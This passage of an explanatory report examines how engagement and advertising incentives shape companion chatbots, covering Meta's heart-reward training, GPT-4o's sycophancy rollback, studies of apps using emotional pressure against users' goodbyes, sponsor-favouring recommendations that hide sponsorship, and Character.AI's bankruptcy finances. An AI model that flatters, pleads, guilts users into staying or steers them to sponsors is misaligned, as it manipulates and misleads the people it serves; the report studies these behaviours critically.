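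They chose hearts because, of the several user signals they compared, hearts had the strongest positive correlation with retention, here meaning whether new users were still active in their second week. Users whose share of hearted replies was ten percentage points higher had 8% better odds of staying. This is a documented case of a product metric guiding the choice of a training signal, the second link in the chain from revenue to behaviour. The correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay, since cheerful people may give more hearts and also enjoy the product more.

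The team then trained three versions that differed only in how heavily they weighted the heart and tested each on at least a million real prompts.

| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The assistant earned them by becoming more cheerful, using more exclamation marks and asking about half as many follow-up questions. It also said goodbye too soon. Hearts, like the thumbs up that Nie and colleagues advised against rewarding, tend to come at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model had learned to end conversations. In one example, the favoured reply to a user's greeting said it had been nice chatting. In another, the most heavily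 trained version answered gibberish with a farewell, over and over.

According to the paper's introduction, hearts increased "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but both scores fell in the paper's results. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, so this kind of training would probably affect a companion more than an assistant.

A chatbot trained to get heart reactions might give a better reply to a user who can't sleep than one trained to keep people writing, since it would wish the user good night. But it would do so because goodbyes get hearts, and it would be just as quick to say goodbye to someone who had only begun to explain what was wrong.

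In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The update rewarded the model based on users' ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI had tested these changes separately, and each looked beneficial. It believes the ratings probably amplified the shift towards flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases, a user's stored memories made the flattery worse. This matters for companion chatbots, which depend on memory, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

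OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see problems with the model's behaviour, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. OpenAI says this reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. OpenAI researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the pre-release checks. The company has since promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good, and said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback.

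Meta's experiment is the better evidence about cause, because its versions differed only in the weight on hearts. But the GPT-4o episode shows that an experienced developer's ordinary release process let the behaviour into a product that 500 million people used each week.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Goodbyes are useful to study because the user clearly wants to leave, while an engagement metric rewards keeping them in the conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and it rose above half in some of the longest conversations.

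They then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and said it was leaving. Two of the researchers read 200 replies from each app and marked those that used emotional pressure to delay the user's departure.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
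| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37.4% covers the first five apps. Flourish, which showed no manipulation, is a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose goes beyond profit. It is only one app, and it differs from the others in subject and users as well as purpose, but it shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

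The order of the other five doesn't fit a simple explanation based on revenue or training. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads at the time, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the two highest rates of the five and Chai had the lowest. Chai's low rate is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that selecting replies for engagement makes a companion clingy, since Chai had published a paper on selecting replies this way. Its system may have changed in the two years between the studies, or its reward for replies that users accept may have discouraged pleading, which many people dislike.

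De Freitas and colleagues next tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies modelled on the real apps, and people could leave or carry on. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and rated on a 100-point scale how inclined they would be to stop using such an app.

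| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent after the goodbye | Inclination to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user and exists only for them | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43 |
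| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 13.4% | 1.59 | 74 |

(A further 3.2% of the manipulative replies ignored the goodbye, a tactic the experiments left out. Some replies used more than one tactic.)

Every tactic kept people longer. The most effective was the hint, such as "I want to say one more thing", which raised the average stay from 16 seconds to 98. It is also the least surprising result, since almost anyone who hears that will ask what the thing is. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement comes from the hint. The ratio is so large partly because people who got a neutral farewell wrote almost nothing, and the absolute gain was about three messages.

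Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages that followed the other replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In 75% of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the user repeated that they were leaving. In 43%, the user was polite about it, sometimes reassuring the chatbot or offering to come back later. All of these messages would count as successes under an engagement metric.

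The backlash would discourage only some of the tactics. Readers turned against the companion that grabbed an arm or claimed to need them, and were more inclined to warn others about it. The hint provoked no backlash on any of the researchers' measures. A company that tracked both engagement and complaints would therefore learn to drop the pleading and keep the hint. But readers were reacting to a short exchange with an imaginary app, and users who meet the same trick every night might come to resent it. Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found the hint just as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on attachment to the chatbot.

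De Freitas and colleagues show how clinging replies affect users, but leave open whether the apps produce them because of training, a developer's instructions or an accident of fine-tuning. On several of the apps, they talked to popular characters chosen at random, whose personas may call for drama. A model trained on a great deal of romantic fiction might write that its character grabs the user's arm even if it was never rewarded for engagement.

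### Companions that express needs

Some users describe the same behaviour over much longer relationships. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companion users, one woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. When another participant's parents disapproved of her going to a concert, her companion told her they might not understand how precious it was to her. One participant thought a companion might need company more than its user did, citing the messages theirs sent from time to time. A user can evidently read such a message as a sign of loneliness and feel obliged to answer, although Meta presented its characters' follow-up messages as a way to continue interesting conversations.

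These are the recollections of people who chose to talk about their companions, so they can't show how common the behaviour is. Several groups tried to measure it more systematically in 2026. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) separates features of a conversation that may foster overreliance from effects on the user's relationships. The distinction is useful because a user may dismiss a chatbot's possessive behaviour, and a chatbot that behaves well can still become someone's only confidant.

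*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) includes a test of emotional dependence, run on ten models with adult users and users aged 13 to 17. A model fails a criterion if, for example, it expresses love and longing, uses pet names, asks the user to come back, undermines other relationships or encourages a teenager to keep secrets from parents. It passes others by encouraging healthy coping or being open about its limits. A romantic companion's persona might explicitly require several of the failing behaviours, so a test of the underlying model can miss behaviour that appears once a company adds the persona.

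*CompanionBench* (2026) is designed not to reward coldness. Its scale for boundaries and safety gives the lowest mark to a companion that fosters dependence, and also to one that answers distress with a bureaucratic reminder that it is only an AI. The top mark goes to a companion that stays warm, doesn't promise to always be there, and directs people in crisis to human help. A developer could therefore use the benchmark to look for a middle course between the two candidate replies in the one-in-the-morning example. However, the benchmark measures the chatbot's behaviour, so a good score wouldn't show that users were less lonely or slept better.

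The most relevant trial with people is the month-long study by Kirk and colleagues, because it directly changed the model's manner and tracked what happened to users. A benchmark is much cheaper to run, so a company could use one to check every new version before release, much as Meta checked its characters' reward-model scores.

### Advice with a sponsor behind it

A company that sells advertising might also want its chatbot to favour its advertisers. Researchers have tested this favouritism mainly in shopping and travel assistants, by adding a line about sponsors to the system prompt.

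*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The prompt encouraged but didn't order the assistant to favour certain airlines, and the user had to choose between a sponsored flight and an equivalent one at about half the price. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the models from late 2025, the rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

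Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight least often of these four. But in a separate test, where users had asked for a different airline, it failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98% of its sponsored suggestions.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on 12 models. The ten that were not in the original study recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time. The figure was 71% when a different AI model classified the same replies, so the direction of the result is more reliable than any single percentage.

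A test with GPT-3.5 Turbo also varied the site's commission and the user's wealth. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most seven percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. The model was following a suggestion in its instructions, more readily when the user could afford the result, rather than pursuing the company's profit in any meaningful sense.

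Users could easily override the suggestion. When they asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, the ten models' rate fell from 47% to 1%. Part of that drop must come from asking for the cheapest flight, which leaves little to recommend. The operator had less effect when it told GPT-4o to serve only the customer, which reduced that model's rate from 45% to 26%.

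The exception came when the prompt told the assistant to promote payday lenders and the user described being in financial distress. The ten models mentioned the lenders or their loans in 96% of replies, and two OpenAI models did so every time. Maier and colleagues counted mentions by searching for names and phrases, which could include warnings against such a loan, but a manual check suggested that this rarely happened. This finding is the most relevant to companions because people in financial distress are quite likely to tell a companion about it, and unlikely to ask for a comparison table.

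Those studies used scripted customers, but *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a real book from a catalogue, a random fifth of which was secretly designated as sponsored.

| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Share of suspected promotions that were correct* |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
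| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

*People who noticed no bias counted as zero.

Putting the books in a chat made little difference unless the chatbot was instructed to persuade. Labels, the usual protection in advertising, reduced the chatbot's influence by an amount that could be due to chance. The results were similar across the study's five models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

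The readers don't seem to have lost much. When offered a dollar in exchange for their book, they kept it about as often whether or not the chatbot had pushed them, although about five percentage points fewer kept it once they learned of the persuasion. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others, unlike a flight at twice the price. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) argues that, in general, a biased recommendation doesn't show how much a person loses. Its experiment uses simulated shoppers to study a subtler influence, the choice of questions an agent asks before it recommends anything. A company that profits from data already has a reason to make its companion chatbot ask users questions.

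None of these studies tested a chatbot that the customer saw as a friend, so they don't show whether familiarity would make a sales pitch more persuasive or more jarring.

### Trained, prompted or only observed

| Behaviour | What researchers or developers changed | What is known about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging harmful choices in susceptible users | Training on simulated approval | Training caused it, in simulation |
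| More cheerful replies, fewer questions and early goodbyes in Meta AI | The weight on users' hearts | Training caused it, with real users |
| Flattery and validation in GPT-4o | Several parts of training at once | Training caused it; how much came from users' ratings is uncertain |
| Favouring sponsored flights and books | Instructions in the prompt | The prompt caused it |
| Clinging replies to a goodbye in five apps | Nothing | Observed; could be training, personas or prompts |
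| Companions that ask for reassurance | Nothing | Observed in users' accounts |

Chai's experiment doesn't fit neatly into this table. The company's selection of replies caused longer conversations, but nobody has described the behaviour that produced them. The goodbye study doesn't fit neatly either, because its experiments show that a clinging reply causes people to stay, whereas its survey of apps only found that such replies are common. Quoting the two results together can suggest that the researchers found companies training their chatbots to cling, which they don't claim.

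A company could test fairly cheaply whether training for engagement changes how a companion chatbot responds to goodbyes. It would train two copies of the same model with the same persona, only one of them with an engagement reward, and then say goodbye to each a few hundred times. Meta's comparison of three weights on heart reactions had nearly this design, but it tested an assistant, and heart reactions favour ending the conversation.

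The cause of a behaviour also determines how hard it is to remove. An operator can delete a sponsor's line from a prompt in minutes. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery overnight with new instructions, but still had to withdraw the model. If a chatbot's clingy behaviour comes from personas that users wrote, retraining the model may not stop it, and the company would have to restrict characters that people enjoy.

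## What do Character.AI's bankruptcy papers show about the economics?

Character.AI's users spent an average of about two hours a day on the app, but the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets an American business keep running while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 68-page sworn declaration that the chief executive, Colin Adams, made in the Delaware case, No. 26-11603. Character.AI had no other business, so its figures show what companions earned and cost by themselves, unlike Meta's accounts, which combine its characters with everything else it does.

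Adams joined the company late, after his predecessor had left for Disney, and he also works for its proposed financial adviser. His sworn figures deserve more trust than a start-up's projections, but he was trying to win a court's approval for a sale when he explained why the company failed.

### Revenue and costs

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher with the same surname) met at Google while working on its conversational models. According to Contrary Research, they grew frustrated with Google's reluctance to release the technology and left in 2021 to found Character.AI. Its website had more than 200 million visits a month before the company had a mobile app, and OMR's *Millions in revenue with chatbots* described prolonged engagement as the company's top priority. In 2023, investors put in $150 million at a $1 billion valuation.

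The table combines figures from the declaration with figures from earlier press reports. The computing costs come from 404 Media's reporting, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The user count and total revenue for 2025 come from PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, which put revenue at about $30 million a year.

| Monthly figure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
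|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription revenue | $0.6m (January) | About $2.0m (July) | $2.8m (August) |
| Advertising revenue | No in-app ads yet | $0.5m (July) | $2.5m (August) |
| Total revenue | – | About $2.5m (July) | $5.3m (August) |
| Average computing cost | $13.8m | $10m | $7.0m (January to August) |
| Active users | – | 20 million (February) | 12 million (date not given) |

The most widely quoted figures are accurate, with small qualifications. Advertising rose fivefold in 13 months. The loss of "$8 million a month" is the lower end of Adams's range. Rijo also puts computing at 45% of costs. Adding August's revenue to its loss gives total costs of $13.3 million to $14.3 million, and 45% of that is $6.0 million to $6.4 million. Computing costs averaged more over the first eight months of the year, at $7.0 million a month, which would make sense if they were still falling.

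In July 2025, Character.AI's revenue covered about a quarter of that year's average monthly computing bill. By August 2026, it covered about three quarters of the 2026 average. That left nothing for salaries, which cost another $2.5 million a month, or for lawyers, marketing and other expenses.

### What each user earned and cost

Dividing these totals by the number of active users gives a rough idea of what each one was worth.

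| Per active user per month | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | $0.03 | $0.21 |
| Total revenue | $0.13 | $0.44 |
| Computing cost | $0.50 | $0.58 |
| Revenue minus computing cost | −$0.38 | −$0.14 |

The user counts are from different dates and may use different definitions, so the changes between columns are less certain than the totals. If the counts are comparable, computing cost per user rose while the overall bill fell, perhaps because the people who stayed were heavier users.

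If every subscriber paid $9.99 a month, the $2.8 million in monthly subscription revenue would come from about 280,000 people, or 2.3% of active users. The actual number of subscribers could be higher because of app-store commissions and discounts. One subscriber's fee would pay for the computing of about 17 average users, so a subscriber could chat far more than average before becoming unprofitable. The losses came from the other 97% or so of users, who each brought in an average of about 21 cents a month from ads and used about 58 cents of computing.

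The service handled more than a billion queries a day, according to Sacra's investor research, *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*. At 30 billion queries a month, every thousand queries cost about 23 cents to answer and earned about 8 cents from ads. The earlier worked example assumed a cost of $1 and ad revenue of $2. Both assumptions were too high, but more importantly, the example's advertising company made money on each reply, while Character.AI lost money. Some queries may have been background tasks instead of users' messages, which would change both amounts but not their ratio. Advertising would still have covered only 36% of the computing bill.

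These figures are averages, and the computing bill may include training and idle capacity, in which case one more message cost less than the average suggests. Even so, Character.AI probably had little to gain from making a free user's conversation longer, unless the habit eventually led that person to subscribe. In 2023, when investors could hope that revenue would follow, two hours of use a day would have been a reason to value the company at $1 billion, but by 2026 that use was mostly an expense.

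### How the product changed as money ran short

Character.AI began as a free service. Its subscription, c.ai+, sold priority access at busy times, faster replies and extras such as voice calls, according to Sacra. Subscription revenue grew nearly fivefold between January 2024 and August 2026, which Adams attributed to "increased marketing and other efforts". The declaration doesn't include the marketing costs, so it is unclear how much of the growth was profitable.

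The next large change came after the founders returned to Google in 2024, when the company stopped developing its own language models and began adapting open-weight ones, which anyone can download. It also moved to cheaper chips. According to Sacra, an engineering improvement in January 2026 halved the cost of each token. These changes and the smaller audience cut the monthly computing bill to about half its 2024 level.

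A company that loses money on long conversations can shorten them or make each reply cheaper to produce. Character.AI seems to have relied mainly on cheaper replies. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, calls the result "enshittification", a term for making a product worse to get more money out of it. If he is right, the savings made the companions duller or more forgetful. But this is a journalist's judgement, and there seems to be no controlled comparison of the old and new models' replies.

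Character.AI introduced advertising in mid-2025. According to *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures*, its new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, launched a social video feed and signed up brands such as Yelp and Webtoon. The company also began taking ads from several advertising networks, and in March 2026 it renegotiated its share of the revenue with a large provider. A feed suits a company with high computing costs because the same video can be shown to a million people, while every chat reply has to be computed separately. It is unknown how much time users moved from chatting to the feed.

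Advertising revenue per user rose about eightfold while the audience shrank, so the growth came from showing more ads or charging more for them. In-app purchases, introduced in early 2026, added little revenue unless the company counted them as subscriptions, because subscriptions and advertising account for the whole $5.3 million.

Finally, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. It had set November 2025 as the cut-off, though the declaration describes several months of tightening that began in October. The active-user count in the declaration is 40% lower than the count for February 2025. The ban must have caused some of that fall, but weaker models, more ads and competition could explain the rest. Revenue doubled over roughly the same period, so any income the company lost from teenagers was less than it gained elsewhere.

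Because Character.AI changed its revenue model, it could have provided unusually good evidence of whether advertising changes a companion's behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard included the app in their goodbye test, apparently before it carried ads. If someone had repeated the test in the summer of 2026, a large change in the results would have suggested that advertising had an effect, although the underlying models had changed too. No one seems to have done so. The financial figures show that the company came to depend on advertising for almost half its revenue, but not whether it then changed what it measured or trained for.

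### Why a platform can afford heavy use

Sacra's *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat* argues that Google, Meta and OpenAI can offer characters at a loss, because the characters keep people using products that earn money in other ways. Character.AI had to pay for the same conversations out of its small revenue, so competition from free products hurt it more.

Character.AI was losing money at a rate of about $100 million a year, which is a small sum for Meta. Meta also earns far more from each hour of a user's attention. Character.AI's ads brought in about a third of a cent per hour if all 12 million of its users spent two hours there every day, or about one cent if they did so only one day in three. The earlier estimate for an American user of Meta's apps was 82 cents per hour. Many of Character.AI's users live in countries where ads are cheaper, but that can't explain most of the gap.

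A platform that can afford heavy use may still not profit from it. If an American Instagram user starts spending two hours a day with one of Meta's characters, and a tenth of that time would otherwise have gone to the feed, Meta loses six hours of feed time a month, worth $4.92. If the conversations instead bring the user back to the app and add twelve minutes a day on the feed, Meta gains $4.92. At Character.AI's average cost, the computing comes to 58 cents a month, so the change in feed time matters about eight times as much to the platform as the cost of running the chat.

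This gives the two kinds of company different reasons to care about engagement. A standalone company that loses money on free conversations needs users to subscribe or watch more ads per message. An incumbent platform can ignore the cost of a long conversation as long as the conversation doesn't replace time on the feed. It should also value frequent short visits, because each one gives the user another chance to look at the feed. It is unknown whether Meta's managers have made this calculation, but the emphasis in its training work on how many days users are active would fit it.

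Being independent doesn't guarantee that a companion app will fail. Sacra reports that Chai, which also has more than 10 million users, reached about $40 million a year in revenue and kept its costs down by using smaller models. That is about $4 per user a year, less than the $5.30 implied by Character.AI's revenue in August 2026. Character.AI's trouble therefore seems to come more from its costs than from its revenue per user, though Sacra doesn't say whether Chai makes a profit.

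### Other explanations for the failure

The company's announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), blames "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Families had sued it over teenagers' suicides and self-harm, and it settled several of those cases in early 2026. Legal costs can't explain the whole failure. Computing and salaries came to $9.5 million a month from January to August 2026, while monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. Even with no legal costs, the company would have lost at least $4.2 million a month. Koebler reports that the company says the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

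The lawsuits may have done more damage by frightening investors. When it filed, Character.AI still had $59.4 million in the bank, enough to cover about seven months of losses at the current rate (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*). If revenue had kept growing as fast as it did between July 2025 and August 2026, and costs had stayed the same, the company would have broken even after about 17 months, having lost roughly $80 million more. It was therefore perhaps $20 million short, before counting its debts of more than $50 million (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*).

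That projection is generous, since growth rarely continues so steadily and part of this growth came from adding ads to an app that had none. But a start-up once valued at $1 billion could ordinarily hope to raise that much. According to Rijo's account of the declaration, lawsuits and regulators scared investors away. The company needed outside money because of its business model, and its legal trouble probably helped prevent it from raising that money.

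Losing teenagers looks like a weaker explanation. State attorneys general say minors hold 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts, or 10% (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Some teenagers surely lied about their age, and they may have chatted more than adults. But heavy users who seldom pay cost the most to serve, so the ban may have reduced losses in the short run. Its long-term cost is harder to judge, because those teenagers might have subscribed as adults.

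The problem began before the founders left. In January 2024, when they still ran the company, subscriptions brought in $0.6 million, while computing cost an average of $13.8 million a month that year. Revenue rose and computing costs fell after they left. Their absence may still have made it harder to raise money or keep staff, and many employees quit because they doubted that the company would survive. With its founders and its own models, Character.AI might have built something people would pay more for, but it would also have had to pay to train those models.

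Companion apps in general did not lack customers. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that they took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as three years earlier. Character.AI was one of the best-known companies in the field and had a huge audience, but its subscriptions would have been at most about 6% of that total.

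### The sale and users' conversations

Disney, which had demanded in 2025 that Character.AI remove its characters, bid $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. It also offered jobs to the staff, and 66 of the 86 people employed full-time at the end of September accepted. When the case began, 18 remained on the payroll, including six on the platform's safety team. Disney did not bid for the app, but a company with a valuable family brand had good reason to avoid the lawsuits and the users' data, whatever it thought of the business.

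On November 14, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the rest, at $10 million. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the sale would include the app, the AI models, the brand, users' accounts and conversations, advertising data and the company's accounts with ad networks. The judge allowed the bid on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

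The price rose at auction on December 1. Smirks and Pangs won with a bid worth more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. The full bid equals about six months of the app's revenue. In August 2025, the company was trying to raise money at a valuation of 33 times its annual revenue.

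As of December 5, 2026, neither sale is final. The court will consider both on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month. Character.AI says this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because the new owner will keep the platform running and users will keep their characters and chat histories. It also says no under-18 accounts or associated data will transfer. Excluding them depends on knowing which accounts belong to minors, so conversations from a teenager who claimed to be an adult could still go to the buyer.

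Adults' conversations will move with the app. Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract signed in November required a court order allowing the transfer without further consent from users, and that the company's privacy promises in the contract end when the sale closes. An earlier draft left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia wanted for users' data. By late November, 42 attorneys general were trying to block the sale, and the judge could still attach conditions to it.

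Users can delete their accounts or export their data if they know about the bankruptcy case. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company told users through blog posts and links in the app instead of writing to them. The 163 million includes past users, many of whom no longer open the app. Someone who confided in a character in 2023 and never returned may not learn that the conversation is about to be transferred to a new owner. That owner will also take over the app's advertising accounts and losses.

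## Do companies with other revenue models build different companions?

Comparing Meta with other companies is another way to test whether a company's revenue model shapes how its companion behaves. If it does, a company that charges a flat fee should want users to become attached but gain little from long conversations. A company that sells ads should want people to use its companion more, and should keep sexual content out of the chat if its ads appear there. A company that makes its money elsewhere should find it easiest to avoid encouraging attachment or heavy use.

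### MiniMax's two apps

MiniMax, an AI company based in Shanghai, has published its companions' revenue by source and described how it trains them. Its apps, Talkie outside China and Xingye inside it, let users talk and role-play with characters. The figures below come from the draft prospectus MiniMax prepared before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Talkie and Xingye | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–Sept 2024 | Jan–Sept 2025 |
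|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | None | $14.6m (75%) | $9.9m (73%) | $11.2m (60%) |
| Subscriptions | $0.6m (78%) | $4.0m (20%) | $2.9m (22%) | $6.6m (35%) |
| In-app top-ups | $0.2m (22%) | $0.9m (5%) | $0.7m (5%) | $1.0m (5%) |
| Average monthly active users | 2.9m | 14.7m | 12.4m | 20.1m |
| Users who paid at least once | 0.12m | 0.59m | 0.49m | 1.39m |

In MiniMax's first full year of advertising, ads went from none of its apps' revenue to three quarters of it. Subscriptions then grew faster than advertising. Between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, monthly advertising revenue per active user fell from 8.9 cents to 6.2, while users' payments rose from 3.3 cents to 4.2. The total of about 10 cents is close to the 13 cents a month that Character.AI earned per user in 2025.

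Few companies have linked engagement with a companion to advertising revenue as openly as MiniMax, which expected advertising to keep contributing revenue as its "user base and engagement levels expand". The company records most of its advertising revenue when a user views or clicks on an ad.

MiniMax's engineers describe M2-her, the model behind both apps, in *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*. Before mid-2024, the team judged new versions mainly by A/B tests that compared how long people remained users, how much time they spent and how many turns their conversations lasted. The apps had no advertising revenue in 2023, so MiniMax was apparently using engagement metrics before it made money from ads. This counts against the idea that advertising led it to choose those metrics, although a start-up funded by investors may have planned to sell ads from the beginning.

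MiniMax then began to rely less on those tests, while ads were bringing in most of the apps' money. Its reasons were that a test could take a week or more and that regular users often rejected a new model, even a better one, because a familiar character suddenly sounded different. Some switched back to the old version.

The engineers built a benchmark to replace much of this testing. One model plays both the character and the user for 100 turns, and another checks for mistakes such as contradictions, repetition or a character who speaks on the user's behalf. MiniMax values the benchmark because its scores closely track results from tests on real users. Engagement therefore still indirectly influences which versions look good.

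One of the mistakes is a reply without a "hook", an opening that invites the user to answer. This is reasonable for interactive fiction, since a paragraph of scenery gives the user nothing to respond to, but a plain "good night" has no hook either. MiniMax also praises M2-her for skipping ahead after two characters walk away from each other, with a line such as "Three hours later", where other models let them keep chatting. That is better storytelling, and it also turns a farewell into the start of the next scene. Talkie did badly in the Harvard goodbye study, though the study came out before M2-her.

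MiniMax trains the model on the behaviour of annotators who use the apps as ordinary users would. It records when they ask for a different reply, tap like or dislike, stay longer or write more. According to its analysis, session length predicted satisfaction very well, and the number of turns predicted it less well. MiniMax doesn't explain how it measured satisfaction, so this finding is hard to assess. People may stay because they are enjoying the story or because it never reaches a stopping point.

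Training on the raw signals taught the model to write controversial or "clickbait" replies, much as Pang and colleagues had found at Meta. MiniMax now corrects for differences between annotators, discards popular replies that fall below a quality standard and stops training early. These methods are similar to Meta's. Any company that trains a character on human reactions would run into the same problems, so the similarity may not come from the two companies' shared dependence on ads.

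More recent accounts don't show whether the apps continued to move from ads towards subscriptions. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) combines revenue from Talkie and Xingye with that of the company's other consumer products, for a total of $53.1 million. The company attributed these products' growth mainly to higher engagement and users' greater willingness to pay. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that consumer products supplied 36.6% of total revenue in that period, down from 69.7% a year earlier, and brought in less than sales of AI models to developers and businesses. Companions are becoming a smaller part of MiniMax's business, so the company may soon be able to accept a choice that makes people use them somewhat less.

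### Replika and Ani

Replika has long sold subscriptions, and romance was part of what subscribers paid for. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, blocked erotic role-play. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Companions that subscribers had talked to for months now changed the subject when a conversation turned sexual, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide-prevention resources. De Freitas and colleagues found that users felt their companion had become someone else and mourned the one they had lost. In late March, Luka restored the feature only for people who had joined before February.

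Luka would hardly have removed a feature its subscribers valued so much if it cared only about next month's renewals. Regulators and the founder's wishes evidently influenced the decision too. The partial reversal fits the revenue argument better, because Luka restored the feature for existing customers, who could cancel, and withheld it from people who had never paid for it. But Luka may instead have felt that it owed something to the users it had hurt.

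The episode also complicates the idea that a monthly fee lets users make a considered judgement about a companion. Cancelling is harder for someone who would miss the companion as they would miss a person than for someone tired of a music service. Renewal may then reflect how painful leaving would be, which is close to critics' worry about engagement metrics.

In a 2024 talk, Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, warned against companions that maximise engagement and proposed human flourishing as the goal. Yet in the goodbye study, Replika answered 31% of farewells manipulatively, more than twice the rate of Chai, which carried ads. If revenue explains Replika's behaviour, it must be because such replies keep people subscribing, which the study didn't test.

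Elon Musk's company xAI went much further in July 2025, when it added Ani, an animated woman in a gothic dress, to its Grok app, at first only for subscribers. Users raised an affection score by pleasing her, and higher levels unlocked more revealing clothes and more sexual behaviour. According to instructions that users extracted from the app, the model was to play a jealous girlfriend who was "crazy in love" and in a codependent relationship with the user. Some users also reported getting notifications from Ani meant to draw them back to the app. xAI later added other characters, including Valentine, a brooding boyfriend.

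Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Companion Piece* collects early users' accounts. One tester set the age in the app to 12 and still received fully explicit replies. Apple's store then rated the app as suitable for children 12 and over. Another described Ani trying to build intimacy by getting to know "the real you", while hinting heavily at sex. These are a few people's impressions, but the instructions make them easy to believe.

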